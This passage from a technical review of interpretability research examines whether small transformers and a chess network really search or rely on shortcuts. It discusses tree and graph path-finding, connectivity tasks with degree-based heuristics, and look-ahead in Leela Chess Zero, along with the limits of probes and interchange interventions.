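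Probes support this account. The researchers could not read the current node's children from the last position at all after layer 4, but after layer 6 they could read them with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that counts both misses and false alarms) of 0.98. They could also read which children were leaves, with a score of 0.96.

The heuristic works well because long paths leave few nodes for other branches. A path of 13 edges uses 14 of the 16 nodes. The heuristic doesn't help when the wrong child also has a child, but with only two nodes left over, this can happen at most once along the path. An accuracy of 99.7% on random trees is therefore weak evidence of how far the network can search.

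A harder test would use trees with two long branches. A tree with two branches of seven edges each has only 15 nodes, so the network could take it as input. Neither child of the root is a leaf, so the heuristic can't choose between them, and the climb from the goal stops two edges short. The network would have to join paths to do better than chance on the first step, and its success should depend on whether a register token starts from a useful node. Such trees are rare in random samples, so the network could fail on all of them and still have high overall accuracy.

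In a final experiment, Brinkmann and colleagues repeated the scrubbing but left alone what the last two heads take from the register tokens and from the positions that hold edges. This recovered most of the performance on paths of every length, which shows that the information the late layers need for long paths comes from those positions. It is weaker evidence about what the positions carry, because the experiment excluded them from the swaps. In effect, the experiment tests a causal model that is specific for most of the network and trivial for the rest.

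The stated boundary also needs a condition on edge order. The researchers trained the network on edges in random order but analyzed only inputs that list the edges from the leaves up to the root. They saw similar mechanisms for other orders, with some differences in which positions serve as register tokens, but describe those observations as preliminary. They have therefore tested the climb only on inputs with a goal at most five edges away and edges listed from the leaves up to the root.

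### Graphs that leave no room for shortcuts

The long paths in Brinkmann's trees show that distance can be a poor measure of how much search a problem requires. Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, use a better one, which they call lookahead. Their networks receive a directed graph without cycles, a start and a goal, and have to name the next node on a path to the goal. Let P be the path from the start to the goal, and let S₁, S₂ and so on be the paths from the start that otherwise share no nodes with P. Then

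lookahead = min( |P|, maxᵢ |Sᵢ| )

where |P| is the number of edges in P. The reason for the minimum is that a search can stop either when it reaches the goal or when it has ruled out every alternative. In the small tree, node 5 is two edges from node 1, but the only alternative ends after one edge, so the lookahead is 1. This is also the situation in which the rule "avoid the dead end" works. For the first step of a 13-edge path in a 16-node tree, the lookahead can't be more than 2.

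Saparov and colleagues used three kinds of training graph:

- **Naïve:** edges join nodes at random. The lookahead is usually 1 or 2, and values above 6 almost never occur.
- **Star:** several chains of equal length leave the start, and the goal is at the end of one of them.
- **Balanced:** every lookahead is equally common, and extra nodes and edges remove clues to the answer. Without them, for example, the start would be the only node that no edge leads into.

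They trained a separate six-layer network on each kind of graph, using 883 million examples with up to 41 nodes. The network trained on naïve graphs did badly at larger lookaheads, including some that occurred in its training data, such as 5. The one trained on star graphs did reasonably well on balanced graphs but less well on naïve ones. The network trained on balanced graphs was almost perfect on all three kinds, up to a lookahead of 20, the largest that fits in the input.

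These networks succeeded on different inputs because of their training data. They had the same number of layers, so depth can't explain the difference. Random graphs seldom require a long search, so training on them does little to reward a network for learning one.

#### Doubling the distance

The networks that succeeded seem to use an algorithm that extends its reach much faster than one edge per layer. At each node's position, the network stores the set of nodes reachable from that node, and each layer merges sets. In a chain from node 1 to node 5, for example, node 1's set might at first contain only node 2, and node 3's set only node 4. After one merge, node 1's set includes node 3, and node 3's set includes node 5. A second merge adds node 5 to node 1's set. Saparov and colleagues call this path-merging. The network could also run it backwards, by storing the nodes from which each node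 is reachable.

This resembles how Brinkmann's network joins paths, but here it happens at every node. It may have helped that Saparov and colleagues let every position draw on all the others, whereas each position in Brinkmann's network can draw only on earlier ones.

If the first layer finds each node's neighbours and every later layer doubles the distance covered, six layers can cover 32 steps. Saparov and colleagues also trained a network of the same size on balanced graphs with lookaheads of at most 12. It worked at lookaheads of 13 and 14 but not beyond, so it fell short of both the 32 steps its layers would have allowed and 16, the next power of two.

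The reason is that the network didn't always merge the largest sets available. It didn't need to during training, because six layers were more than enough for 12 steps. For example, a network that reached distances of 1, 2, 4, 7, 10 and 14 after successive layers would solve every training problem but fail at 15. So even someone who knew the algorithm and the number of layers would have predicted the wrong boundary. In this case, the longest search in the training data gave a better estimate.

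### Checking the algorithm one input at a time

The evidence for path-merging comes from a method that gives a verdict on each input, which avoids the problem of choosing a region after seeing which pairs of inputs passed. For one input, it works as follows:

1. Run the network and record how much each position draws on every other position in each layer.
2. Change these connections one at a time, and keep those that matter, either because the score of the network's answer falls or because a later important connection changes.
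3. For each connection kept, change parts of the input to find out which nodes and positions it depends on.
4. Starting from the first layer, keep only the connections that depend on information which earlier connections have already delivered.
5. Discard connections that do not contribute to the answer, and check whether the remaining ones merge paths.

Path-merging explains an input if an unbroken series of merges carries every node on the path from the start to the goal into the final position. Saparov and colleagues checked 2,000 new inputs, 100 for each lookahead, and found that path-merging explained almost all of them for the trained networks. The method did not find the algorithm in a network with random weights.

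The untrained network shows that the method doesn't find path-merging in every network. But this is a weak test, because an untrained network can't solve the task and there is no particular reason to expect it to carry information about the path to the final position. A stricter control would be a network that gets most answers right with a known shortcut. If the method found path-merging there too, its results on the trained networks would mean much less.

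The criterion also doesn't detect other processes. The researchers sort connections into merges and copies from nodes that the start or the goal can reach, and discard the rest. A heuristic could therefore contribute to the same answer without affecting whether the criterion is met. Saparov and colleagues acknowledge that their networks may use other algorithms or heuristics at the same time on some examples. "Path-merging explains this input" therefore means that the network contains a complete route for the search, not that the search alone determines the answer.

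The coverage figure is still more useful than most. The researchers fixed the criterion for a single input without reference to the others, and they sampled every lookahead equally so that easy problems can't dominate the result. An investigator could combine the two approaches by first using this method to find the inputs that path-merging explains. Swaps on new inputs of the same kind would then test whether changing a stored set of reachable nodes changes the answer as the algorithm predicts.

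### Does the number of layers set the limit?

Depth is an even worse guide in *The Depth Ceiling*, where Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) trained eight-layer transformers on star graphs, with the start at the centre and the goal at the end of one branch. All branches have the same length, so nothing near the start reveals the right one. Unlike Saparov and colleagues, they trained each network on branches of a single length. Networks learned to find the goal three edges away when there were two to five branches, but every network trained on branches of four edges did no better than chance. Using 16 or 32 layers made no difference.

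The table compares these results with the limit that would apply if the network climbed one edge per layer. For star graphs, lookahead and distance are the same.

| Network | Layers | Limit at one edge per layer | Distances in training | Limit found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brinkmann and colleagues | 6 | 5 | Mixed | 5, for the climb from the goal |
| Saparov and colleagues | 6 | 5 | Lookahead up to 12 | 14 |
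| Saparov and colleagues | 6 | 5 | Lookahead up to 20 | 20, the largest possible |
| Xu and colleagues | 8 | 7 | One fixed distance | 3 |
| Xu and colleagues | 32 | 31 | One fixed distance | 3 |

Xu and colleagues explain the difference by distinguishing what a network can do from what it can learn through training. A network whose training includes short paths can learn to take one or two steps and then repeat them. But if every path has four edges, a search that covers only three brings no benefit during training. In their experiments, the networks first learned to name any neighbour of the start, then either improved suddenly to near-perfect accuracy or began to memorise the training graphs.

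Another of their experiments supports this explanation. They first trained the small transformer to write out each step of the search, then gradually removed the written steps from training. With two branches, it learned to search six edges in a single pass. The limit of three therefore reflects what the network could learn from final answers alone.

Larger language models show the same gap. After further training on star graphs, the best of them learned to search branches up to five edges long. None learned from graphs with six-edge branches, but models trained on five-edge branches could often search longer ones, up to about eight edges. A network may therefore be able to carry out longer searches than it could have learned directly.

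A network's errors on long paths can help to show how it chose its answers. A heuristic that chooses among the current node's children should produce wrong children, whereas a search that climbs from the goal and runs out of layers should stop at a node further along the correct branch. When Xu and colleagues tested language models on branches longer than those in training, many of the errors were nodes further along the correct branch, including 95% of the errors made by Qwen2.5-7B. These errors suggest an unfinished search, so not all failures beyond the boundary should be attributed to heuristics. Larger models made fewer such errors, and the researchers hypothesize that this is because they had learned several strategies.

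The evidence that these networks climb from the goal is weaker than the evidence for Brinkmann's. In the small transformers that succeeded with three or more branches, attention concentrated on the edges between the goal and the start, while in those that failed it spread almost evenly. But Xu and colleagues did not swap internal states, and attention alone doesn't show how a network uses the information it collects.

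#### What the theoretical results add

Theory gives a more optimistic picture of what depth allows. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* constructs a transformer with k layers that can check for the goal up to 1 + 2^(k−3) edges ahead before each move, which is nine edges for six layers. Three of the layers do work other than doubling the distance, such as collecting each node's neighbours and choosing the next move. The construction doesn't rule out looking further with the same depth, and the networks of Saparov and colleagues did.

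The proof that training can find such an algorithm is much narrower. It covers only a two-layer network that has its first layer fixed in advance, writes down every step of its search, and is trained on examples with a special structure. So the exponential formula describes what a network could do with the right weights, but can't be used to predict where a trained network will stop.

When a network can write down its steps, its number of layers no longer limits the length of the path it can find. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent*, proved that a transformer with a single layer can learn the tree task of Brinkmann and colleagues. The transformer first writes the path from the goal up to the root, then writes it again in reverse. One attention head finds the next node, and another keeps track of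 which half of the task the network is doing. Each written step gives the network another pass through its layer. Xu and colleagues found the same in practice. Once their small network could write out the climb to the root, it needed only 20 training updates to solve graphs with branches of 20 edges.

*Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also gives exact conditions. It constructs a transformer for random depth-first search that works whenever every node above the leaves has the same fixed number of children and the tree is no deeper than a chosen limit, with any leaf as the goal. The theorem states these conditions for a network built by hand, so an investigator studying a trained network has to find out whether its weights implement the same construction.

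#### What an investigator can predict

The number of layers alone poorly predicts where search stops. Six-layer networks stopped at 5, 14 or 20 edges, and a 32-layer network could not learn to search four edges. Depth is a useful predictor when we also know how far the search advances in each layer, but even then it gives only an upper limit for that algorithm. The range of distances in training can lower the limit considerably.

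Brinkmann's network is the best case because the investigators knew it climbed one edge per layer, and two experiments found a change at the predicted distance. But they studied only one network, so the rule L − 1 has been tested at only one value of L. The obvious next test is to train an eight-layer version on the same mixture of trees, using trees large enough to contain long side branches, and check whether its climb stops at seven edges. If it still stopped at five, the training data would be a likelier explanation for the boundary than the number of layers. If it went well beyond seven, it would probably be merging paths instead of climbing one edge at a time, and the investigators would need a different causal model before testing where its search ends.

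## Do search and shortcut take turns or run together? Evidence from graph connectivity

The late layers of Brinkmann's path-finding network contain both a search and a heuristic, but the experiments don't show how the two combine. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied a simpler task that allows a more exact answer. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, they trained transformers to decide which nodes of a graph are connected, and analysed a simplified network whose equations contain the search and the shortcut as separate terms. Both terms act on every input, so this network is a blended mixture, even though its answers can look as if it switches between them.

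The input is an undirected graph, written as a table A with one row and one column per node. An entry is 1 if the two nodes share an edge or are the same node, and 0 otherwise. The network has to output a table of the same size showing whether a path joins each pair of nodes.

Multiplying A by itself solves this task. Entry (i, j) of A^k counts the walks of k steps from i to j. Each node counts as its own neighbour, so a walk can also stay where it is, and the entry is positive exactly when j is at most k edges from i. For the chain 1–2–3:

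```
A =  1 1 0      A² =  2 2 1
     1 1 1            2 3 2
     0 1 1            1 2 2
```

Nodes 1 and 3 share no edge, so their entry in A is 0, but their entry in A² is 1 because a two-step walk connects them through node 2. In a graph of n nodes, no shortest path has more than n − 1 edges, so A^(n−1) shows whether each pair is connected. Computing this power counts as search because it extends paths from every node step by step, much as the path-merging transformers of Saparov and colleagues do.

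### A limit of 3^L edges

The simplified network, called a disentangled transformer, consists only of attention layers. Each layer appends its result to the earlier ones instead of adding it to them. The network starts with h = [I, A], where I is the identity matrix, and each layer appends

(1/n) · ReLU(h W hᵀ) · h

W holds the layer's weights, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The final score for each pair of nodes is the sum of the corresponding entries in all the blocks of h.

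If W is the identity, each layer triples the distance that the network covers. Suppose h contains A^m, so that each node has a record of the nodes within m edges. The product h hᵀ compares the records of two nodes and is positive if they overlap, which can happen when the nodes are up to 2m edges apart. The second multiplication then gives each node the records of all the nodes it matched, and these reach m edges further. The result is A^(3m). After L layers the network covers 3^L edges, so two layers are enough for any graph with a diameter of at most 9. (The diameter is the longest distance between two connected nodes.)

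Ye and colleagues also prove that no choice of non-negative weights can do better. For any such weights, they construct a graph of diameter 3^L + 1 that the network gets wrong. There are two cases:

- On some graph, some layer gives a positive score to two nodes with no path between them. Only a limited number of nodes and edges produce this score, and without negative weights nothing elsewhere can cancel it. A new graph can therefore contain a copy of those nodes and edges, plus a separate chain of 3^L + 1 edges. The network makes the same mistake on it.
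- No layer does this on any graph. Information about a node then travels only along edges, and each layer can at most triple the distance it has covered. Two nodes 3^L + 1 edges apart get a score of zero, so the network misses the connection.

Trained networks were reliable only up to the distance the theorem predicts. Simplified networks with two layers were over 99% accurate for nodes up to 9 edges apart, and those with three layers for nodes up to 27 edges apart. Both were unreliable beyond those distances, although their weights were not constrained to be non-negative. A standard two-layer transformer was also reliable only up to nine edges.

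### Two chains of ten nodes

A network that could search nine edges may still not do so. Ye and colleagues trained standard two-layer transformers on random graphs of 20 nodes, in which each possible edge had an 8% chance of being present. The networks got nearly every new graph of this kind entirely right. The researchers then tested them on graphs made of two separate chains of ten nodes. The longest distance in such a graph is nine edges, which is within the networks' capacity, but they got almost none of these graphs entirely right.

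This measure is strict. The graph has 190 pairs of nodes, so a network that got 98% of pairs right, with independent errors, would get only about 2% of graphs entirely right. But the networks also failed on two separate cliques of ten nodes, where all connected nodes are one edge apart and the right answer is therefore a copy of the input.

A likely explanation is that the network relies on each node's degree, the number of neighbours it has. In a random graph, nodes with many neighbours usually belong to the same large component, so two such nodes are probably connected and this rule can do well. In the two cliques, every node has many neighbours, so the same rule wrongly treats all 20 nodes as connected.

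### Paths and degrees in the same weights

The right answer doesn't depend on how we number the nodes. Suppose that each layer respects this symmetry, so that renumbering the nodes only renumbers the layer's output. Ye and colleagues prove that W then consists of n × n blocks, each with one value along its diagonal and one value everywhere else. In symbols,

W = P ⊗ I + Q ⊗ J

J is a table filled with ones, and P and Q are small tables of numbers. The symbol ⊗ means that each number in P multiplies its own copy of I, and each number in Q multiplies its own copy of J. The P part combines information only along paths in the graph, while the Q part uses totals such as degrees, without using which particular nodes share an edge.

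The effect is easiest to see with one layer. If we keep only the term that reaches furthest and drop the factor 1/n, the score for nodes i and j is

score(i, j) = a · (three-step walks from i to j) + b · (degree of i) · (total degree of j's neighbours)

Here a comes from P and b from Q, and each node again counts as its own neighbour. The first term is zero unless a path of at most three edges joins the two nodes. The second term is positive for every pair of nodes in every graph.

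For example, let a = 1 and b = 0.01, and suppose the network answers "connected" when the score is above 0.5. The table gives the scores for nodes well inside the ten-node chains and nodes in the ten-node cliques.

| Pair of nodes | Path term | Degree term | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same chain, three edges apart | 1 | 0.27 | 1.27 | Connected |
| Same chain, four edges apart | 0 | 0.27 | 0.27 | Not connected (wrong) |
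| Different chains | 0 | 0.27 | 0.27 | Not connected |
| Same clique | 100 | 10 | 110 | Connected |
| Different cliques | 0 | 10 | 10 | Connected (wrong) |

The network always adds both terms, with the same a and b for every graph, and its answer depends on which term is large enough to matter. Someone who saw only these answers might wrongly conclude that the network searches in sparse graphs and switches to using degrees in dense ones.

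With more layers, the two channels also interact. If the degree term in the first layer links two separate cliques, the path term in the second layer extends paths through the false link. The weights still split into two parts, but the output is no longer the sum of a search result and a heuristic result.

A shortcut can depend on search even more directly. In *MINAR*, He, Jenne and colleagues (2026) trained a graph neural network, which passes messages along the edges of its input, to find shortest distances and reachable nodes at the same time. The network learned to use the distance it computed for the first task to judge whether a node was reachable.

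### Which graphs strengthen the shortcut

In the illustration, raising b to 0.02 would increase the degree term in the chains to 0.54. The network would then correctly connect nodes four edges apart, but it would also connect nodes in different chains. Whether training raises or lowers b depends on how often each effect occurs in the data. Up to a constant, the pressure against the degree channel is

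Σ(unconnected pairs) D − Σ(connected pairs) D · (1 − φ)/φ

D is how much a stronger degree channel would raise a pair's score, and φ is the network's predicted probability that the pair is connected. Training weakens the channel when the total is positive and strengthens it when the total is negative. A connected pair has a weight of 0.01 if φ is 0.99, but 9 if φ is 0.1.

This is why distances in the training graphs matter. The path channel can raise φ for every connected pair within 3^L edges. After that, those pairs contribute little to the degree channel's growth, and the unconnected pairs push it towards zero. But the path channel can't raise φ for connected pairs that are further apart. Only the degree channel can, so training on graphs beyond the network's capacity keeps strengthening the shortcut. Early in training, the network's predictions are uncertain for every pair, and both channels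 grow. In a one-layer network, this phase lasted about 200 of 10,000 training steps.

*From Shortcut to Induction Head* (2025) proves that training data has a similar effect on whether a network learns a shortcut based on position or a circuit that copies what followed an earlier occurrence of the same symbol.

Ye and colleagues prove that the degree channel is zero wherever training settles, provided that the pressure from unconnected pairs is greater than the reward from connected ones. The theorem does not guarantee that graphs within capacity will meet this condition, so the case for restricting the training data rests largely on experiments.

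### Training only on graphs within capacity

The researchers first trained one-layer simplified networks, which have a capacity of three edges, on random graphs of eight nodes. They measured each channel's share of the squared weights. With no restriction on the graphs, the degree channel's share rose and then fell. When they used only graphs with a diameter of at most 3, the degree channel's share never grew, and the path channel's share approached 100%.

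Graphs exactly at the limit also mattered. Networks trained on diameters of at most 2 handled two chains of length 2 but not two of length 3. Those trained on diameters of up to 4 struggled to learn the search at all. A maximum diameter of 3 gave the best results across both tests.

With a few graphs beyond capacity, the network still got the chains entirely right as long as the path channel had more than roughly 90% of the squared weights. But chains are an easy test for a network that still partly relies on degree counting, because their nodes have so few neighbours. In the illustration, the same b produces a degree term of 0.27 in the chains and 10 in the cliques. A network could therefore get chains right and still wrongly treat separate cliques as connected.

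The restriction also worked for standard two-layer transformers. The researchers trained them on a billion random graphs of 20 nodes, with or without a maximum diameter of 9. Only the network trained with the restriction learned to solve the two ten-node chains, and it also did better on the two cliques. This is good evidence that long distances in the training data encouraged the shortcut.

The results from deeper networks fit this explanation less well. Before restricting the data, the researchers had tried adding layers, and the deeper networks failed on the new graphs too. A three-layer network should handle paths of up to 27 edges, and connected nodes in a 20-node graph are at most 19 edges apart, so none of the training graphs should have exceeded its capacity. Ye and colleagues attribute the failure of deeper networks to a lack of training graphs at the limit of their capacity. That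 could explain errors on paths longer than those in training, but it doesn't obviously explain errors on cliques. Something other than overlong paths probably encourages the shortcut in deeper networks.

### A blend with a single weight

A related model makes the blend even more explicit. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers*, studied a single attention layer that the network applies repeatedly. They prove that, with symmetric training data and a suitable starting point, training leads to a network whose output after t loops is

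H(t) = w(t) · G^(3^t) + (1 − w(t)) · E, with w(t) = γ^((3^t − 1)/2)

G is a version of the adjacency table that spreads information from each node to its neighbours. E, the heuristic, gives every pair of nodes the same value, which makes it cruder than counting degrees. The formula is the general one for a blended mixture, with a weight w that depends on the number of loops but not on the graph.

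Training pushes the single parameter γ further below 1 when more of the training graphs' structure remains unresolved after the loops used in training. If training produces w = 0.8 after two loops, for example, the formula gives w = 0.48 after three loops and 0.11 after four. Extra loops carry information further along paths, but they also shift weight from the paths to the uniform part.

Running a network for more loops can let it solve harder graphs, up to a point. In one experiment, a network was trained with three loops on separate paths of four nodes, then tested on two separate paths of 16 nodes. It identified every connection correctly after six loops, but made mistakes with fewer or more. With too many loops, it incorrectly classified the two paths as connected.

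### Could a trained network still switch?

Ye and colleagues' theory covers only part of what a trained transformer could do. Their simplified network has no feed-forward layers, and their analysis of which graphs strengthen which channel starts with the degree channel at zero. The split into two channels also assumes that renumbering the nodes renumbers every layer's output in the same way, which is only approximately true of trained networks.

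The assumption of non-negative weights matters most here because it rules out a switch. If b could be negative, a large degree term could pull the sum inside ReLU below zero. ReLU would then erase the path term, and the network would stop searching on that input. The researchers did not impose non-negative weights in their experiments, and the trained weights still came close to the form P ⊗ I + Q ⊗ J. But that form allows negative entries in Q, so it doesn't rule out a switch.

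In a standard transformer, feed-forward layers could also suppress one channel on some inputs. The evidence that such networks blend the same two channels is indirect. They have the same limit of nine edges, they fail on graphs where degrees mislead, and restricting the training data helps them too. But a network that switches between search and degree counting might behave the same way.

### What interchange interventions would show

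Ye and colleagues did not run interchange interventions, so the following argument is based on their equations. The first difficulty is choosing what to swap, because the layer adds the path term and the degree term into the same numbers. Copying part of its output from another run therefore transfers both. Swapping only a fixed subspace would not separate them either, because the degree term's pattern changes from graph to graph.

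In the simplified network, an investigator can get around this by splitting the layer into two attention heads, one with weights P ⊗ I and the other with Q ⊗ J. When all weights are non-negative, ReLU has no effect, so the split network gives exactly the same scores as the original. The investigator can then swap the output of the path head and leave the degree head alone. The table shows three such swaps, again with a = 1, b = 0.01 and a threshold of 0.5.

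| Pair in the base graph | Score before | Path term from the source | Score after | Search predicts | Network answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same chain, three edges apart | 1.27 | 0 | 0.27 | Not connected | Not connected |
| Different chains | 0.27 | 1 | 1.27 | Connected | Connected |
| Same clique | 110 | 0 | 10 | Not connected | Connected |

The swaps succeed in the chains and fail in the clique, so a reader who looked only at interchange accuracy would wrongly conclude that the network searches only in sparse graphs. But the swap in the clique still lowers the score from 110 to 10, which shows that search runs there too, alongside the shortcut.

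Investigators studying deeper networks would need to swap activity at more than one site at a time, because the networks' channels interact. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) examines how much investigators miss when they swap activity at only one site per run. In one setting it analyses, with two sites, single-site swaps cannot detect 30% of the dimensions along which candidate mechanisms can differ. With five sites, they cannot detect 71%.

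The closest experiment used a language model and a different task. In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B random walks on a grid or a ring of words and asked it to predict the next word. They then copied the activity at the last word from a run on one graph into a run on the other. In late layers, this transferred almost all of the preference for the first graph's connections. They conclude that the model copies transitions it has seen and, in parallel, infers the graph's structure. However, a swap this late would transfer the preference whichever mechanism produced it. Their observation that the model can represent both graphs at once, in separate subspaces, is better evidence that it does more than copy, but it doesn't show how the two mechanisms combine.

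For a standard transformer, where nobody knows how to separate the channels, changing the input may be more practical. An investigator could join several isolated nodes in a graph into a dense cluster. In a simplified network with only the path channel, this would not change other nodes' scores. In a network with an active degree channel and at least two layers, it would change them, because the second layer uses totals over the whole graph.

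Dong and Qin (2026), in *Evaluating invariance training with certified answer-changing controls in neural graph algorithms*, found this kind of sensitivity in a graph transformer that finds minimum spanning trees, the sets of edges with the lowest total weight that keep a graph connected. They attached 64 new nodes to a 64-node graph through a single edge, which provably leaves the right answer for the original edges unchanged. The network still changed its answer on 53% to 66% of the graphs it had solved perfectly. Removing the connecting edge made little difference, so the extra nodes affected the answer even when no path led to them.

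A network could also pass this test by ignoring all additions to the graph. When Dong and Qin trained networks on smaller graphs to keep their answers stable, the networks' response rate to additions that should change the answer fell from 97.6% to between 66% and 79%. A test for connectivity should therefore include new edges that join two components, since a network that searches has to change its answer in those cases.

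## Does search count when other preferences overrule it? Evidence from chess

In the simplified connectivity network, a large degree term can decide the answer while the path term is still active. Something similar happens in Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program that wasn't built for research. Leela normally combines a neural network with an external Monte Carlo tree search, but its policy network can choose a move by itself in a single pass, and it plays far better than most amateurs that way. Researchers have found that this network looks ahead within the pass, and that its last layers sometimes reject a winning move that earlier layers favoured.

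### Positions that a weaker network gets wrong

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied a version of the network with 15 layers (numbered 0 to 14) and 109 million weights. It represents each of the 64 squares separately, and a move's score depends only on the final activity at the squares where the piece starts and lands. The researchers guessed that the network might also store information about future moves at the squares those moves involve.

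Many good chess moves don't require look-ahead, so they needed positions in which simple heuristics would fail. They started with 900,000 puzzles from the chess site Lichess, each with a single winning move and a known best line of play. A much weaker network, with only 390,000 weights, served as a stand-in for simple heuristics. They kept a puzzle only if it met three conditions:

- The weaker network gives each of the player's moves in the line a probability of at most 10%.
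- Leela gives each of those moves at least 50%.
- The weaker network gives the opponent's reply at least 50%, so the line is predictable.

About 22,500 puzzles remained. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If we count each player's turn as one move, the rook's move is the third.

The researchers also used the weaker network to choose the swaps. For each puzzle, they added, removed or moved one piece so that Leela's probability for the winning move fell below 10% while the weaker network's output hardly changed. They then copied Leela's activity on the altered position into its run on the original. Since the weaker network barely responds to the alteration, a large effect on Leela probably comes from something more sophisticated than the weaker network's heuristics.

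### Evidence that the network uses the third move

Copying the activity at the third move's landing square in layer 10 lowered the log-odds of the winning move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability from 50% to 13%. Excluding the altered square and the first move's landing square, the largest effect at any other square averaged 0.55.

One attention head in layer 12, L12H12, often carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. It has 4,096 attention entries, one for each ordered pair of squares. Zeroing the entry that links these two landing squares lowered the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than zeroing the other 4,095 entries together. Jenner and colleagues also trained a probe that predicted the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained network.

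The swaps are better evidence than the probe, but weaker than an interchange intervention with a predicted answer. They show that damaging the information about the third move makes the winning move less likely, but they don't show that giving the network a different third move would make it switch to the move that one supports. The researchers also followed only one line of play in each position, so they did not test whether the network compares several lines.

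The effects also depend on the type of position. In 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% before the selection, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the player's first move, usually because it captures a sacrificed piece. In puzzles where the two squares differ, most effects were weaker, and the single entry in L12H12 mattered less than the other 4,095 together.

### Longer lines and alternative moves

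Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square. L12H12 matters most when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved and the third move lands elsewhere, especially if the line ends in checkmate. A different head in the same layer responds more strongly in some longer lines without checkmate. When the first three moves land on three different squares, no single head stands out. The claim that L12H12 carries information about the third move is therefore a partial abstraction that covers only some kinds of tactic.

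The same network also holds information about the fifth and seventh moves, although a probe's accuracy was low for the seventh. To test whether the network compares lines, Cruz collected 609 positions with two about equally good lines, in which Leela gave each first move a probability of about one half. Damaging the information at the square where one line's third move lands often made the other line's first move more likely. We would expect this from a network that weighs alternatives, so it is the best evidence here that Leela searches rather than follows a single line.

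But Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching. A network might recognise a familiar mating pattern that involves h4, for example, without working through the moves that lead to it.

### Puzzles that the network solves and then gets wrong

Jenner and colleagues excluded puzzles that Leela fails, because they wouldn't know which of the many wrong lines to look for. This also excluded any puzzle in which the network looks ahead along the right line and then plays something else. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek looked for such puzzles (*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, 2025).

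The method reads out a move after each layer. It sets the contributions of all later layers to zero, keeps the rescaling that those layers apply, and passes the result to the network's usual output stage. It requires no training, which is an advantage because a readout trained to match the final answer would tend to hide disagreements with that answer. The moves read out this way also make a reasonable player. In a tournament between layers, the rating rose from 609 after layer 0 to 1670 after layer 13, and the full network reached 2268.

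In one puzzle, the player can force checkmate in two by capturing a piece on f1 with the queen. The table shows the probabilities, after several layers, of that move and of the retreat that the full network prefers.

| Layer | Winning capture on f1 | Queen retreat to c8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.7% | 0.02% |
| 5 | 66.5% | 0.01% |
| 11 | 60.3% | 0.06% |
| 12 | 88.3% | 0.07% |
| 13 | 30.6% | 2.4% |
| 14 (final) | 5.8% | 37.0% |

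Sandmann and colleagues found 23,601 puzzles that Leela solves and 8,648 "forgotten puzzles" that it solves at some earlier layer but not at the end. They used essentially the same selection rules as Jenner and colleagues. For the forgotten puzzles, they also required Leela to find the player's later moves once the earlier ones had been played.

But an early correct answer doesn't have to come from look-ahead. In the table, the winning capture already ranks highly after layer 0, long before L12H12. Early layers favour captures in general, and 77.9% of the correct moves in forgotten puzzles are captures. In some of the 8,648 puzzles, a crude preference for captures may have given the right answer by chance before later layers discarded it. So we can't treat 8,648 as a count of how often the network overrules its own search.

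### Is look-ahead still active in the forgotten puzzles?

To find out, the researchers repeated the tests of Jenner and colleagues on the forgotten puzzles and found the same pattern, with somewhat smaller effects. Probes predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. In 85.9% of the 5,597 puzzles suitable for the swap, swapping at the third move's landing square had a larger effect than 95% of swaps at random squares. In the puzzle above, removing the single attention entry in L12H12 lowered the final probability of the winning capture from 5.8% to 1.0%. Look-ahead still supported the move, even though the network no longer chose it.

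These tests show that look-ahead contributes to the winning move's score, but not that it was responsible for the earlier correct answer. Sandmann and colleagues tested this more directly by removing look-ahead connections and reading the move after layer 13. The winning move ranked first at that point in 3,781 of the forgotten puzzles. Removing the entry in L12H12 and the corresponding entry in a layer 13 head displaced it in 32.2% of them, compared with 8.4% when the strongest other entry in each head was removed instead.

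The 32.2% is about 1,200 puzzles, or 14% of the forgotten set, and the control suggests that some of those answers were fragile anyway. The test could also miss cases, because the information can travel by other routes and because it leaves out puzzles in which the winning move ranked first only at some other point. There is therefore strong evidence that later processing overrules look-ahead in hundreds of puzzles. For most of the rest, that explanation is plausible but still needs testing.

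In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the winning move still ranked first after the last layer's attention part and lost first place only in the feed-forward part that followed.

### A preference for safe moves

Of the forgotten puzzles, 87.3% involve a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network replaces the winning move with a quiet one. Sandmann and colleagues suspected a learned preference for safety. To measure it, they used hand-written scoring terms from Stockfish 8, an older chess program, for properties such as king safety and threats. For each term c, they calculated how much a layer's choices would change it on average:

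Δc(layer) = Σ p(m) · [c(after move m) − c(now)]

Here p(m) is the probability the layer assigns to move m, and the sum is over all legal moves. On 10,000 positions from games between chess programs, late layers increasingly favoured moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats, and gave less weight to attack.

To change this preference, they found a direction in the network's activity that increases its emphasis on reducing the opponent's threats, and pushed the activity the opposite way at layer 13. The network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, none of which they had used to choose the direction or the strength of the push. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change led the network to solve 519 puzzles it had failed before and fail 129 it had solved before. Pushing in random directions helped much less.

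This is good evidence that the safety preference helps to suppress winning moves. But the same push also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved, so 71.7% can't be taken as the share of puzzles in which the preference had overruled a search. Puzzles often reward risky moves, so a push towards risk can help even when there is no hidden solution to recover. The push worked better than its association with captures, checks and sacrifices would predict, so favouring such moves does not fully explain its effect. The researchers have not identified the parts of the network that implement the preference.

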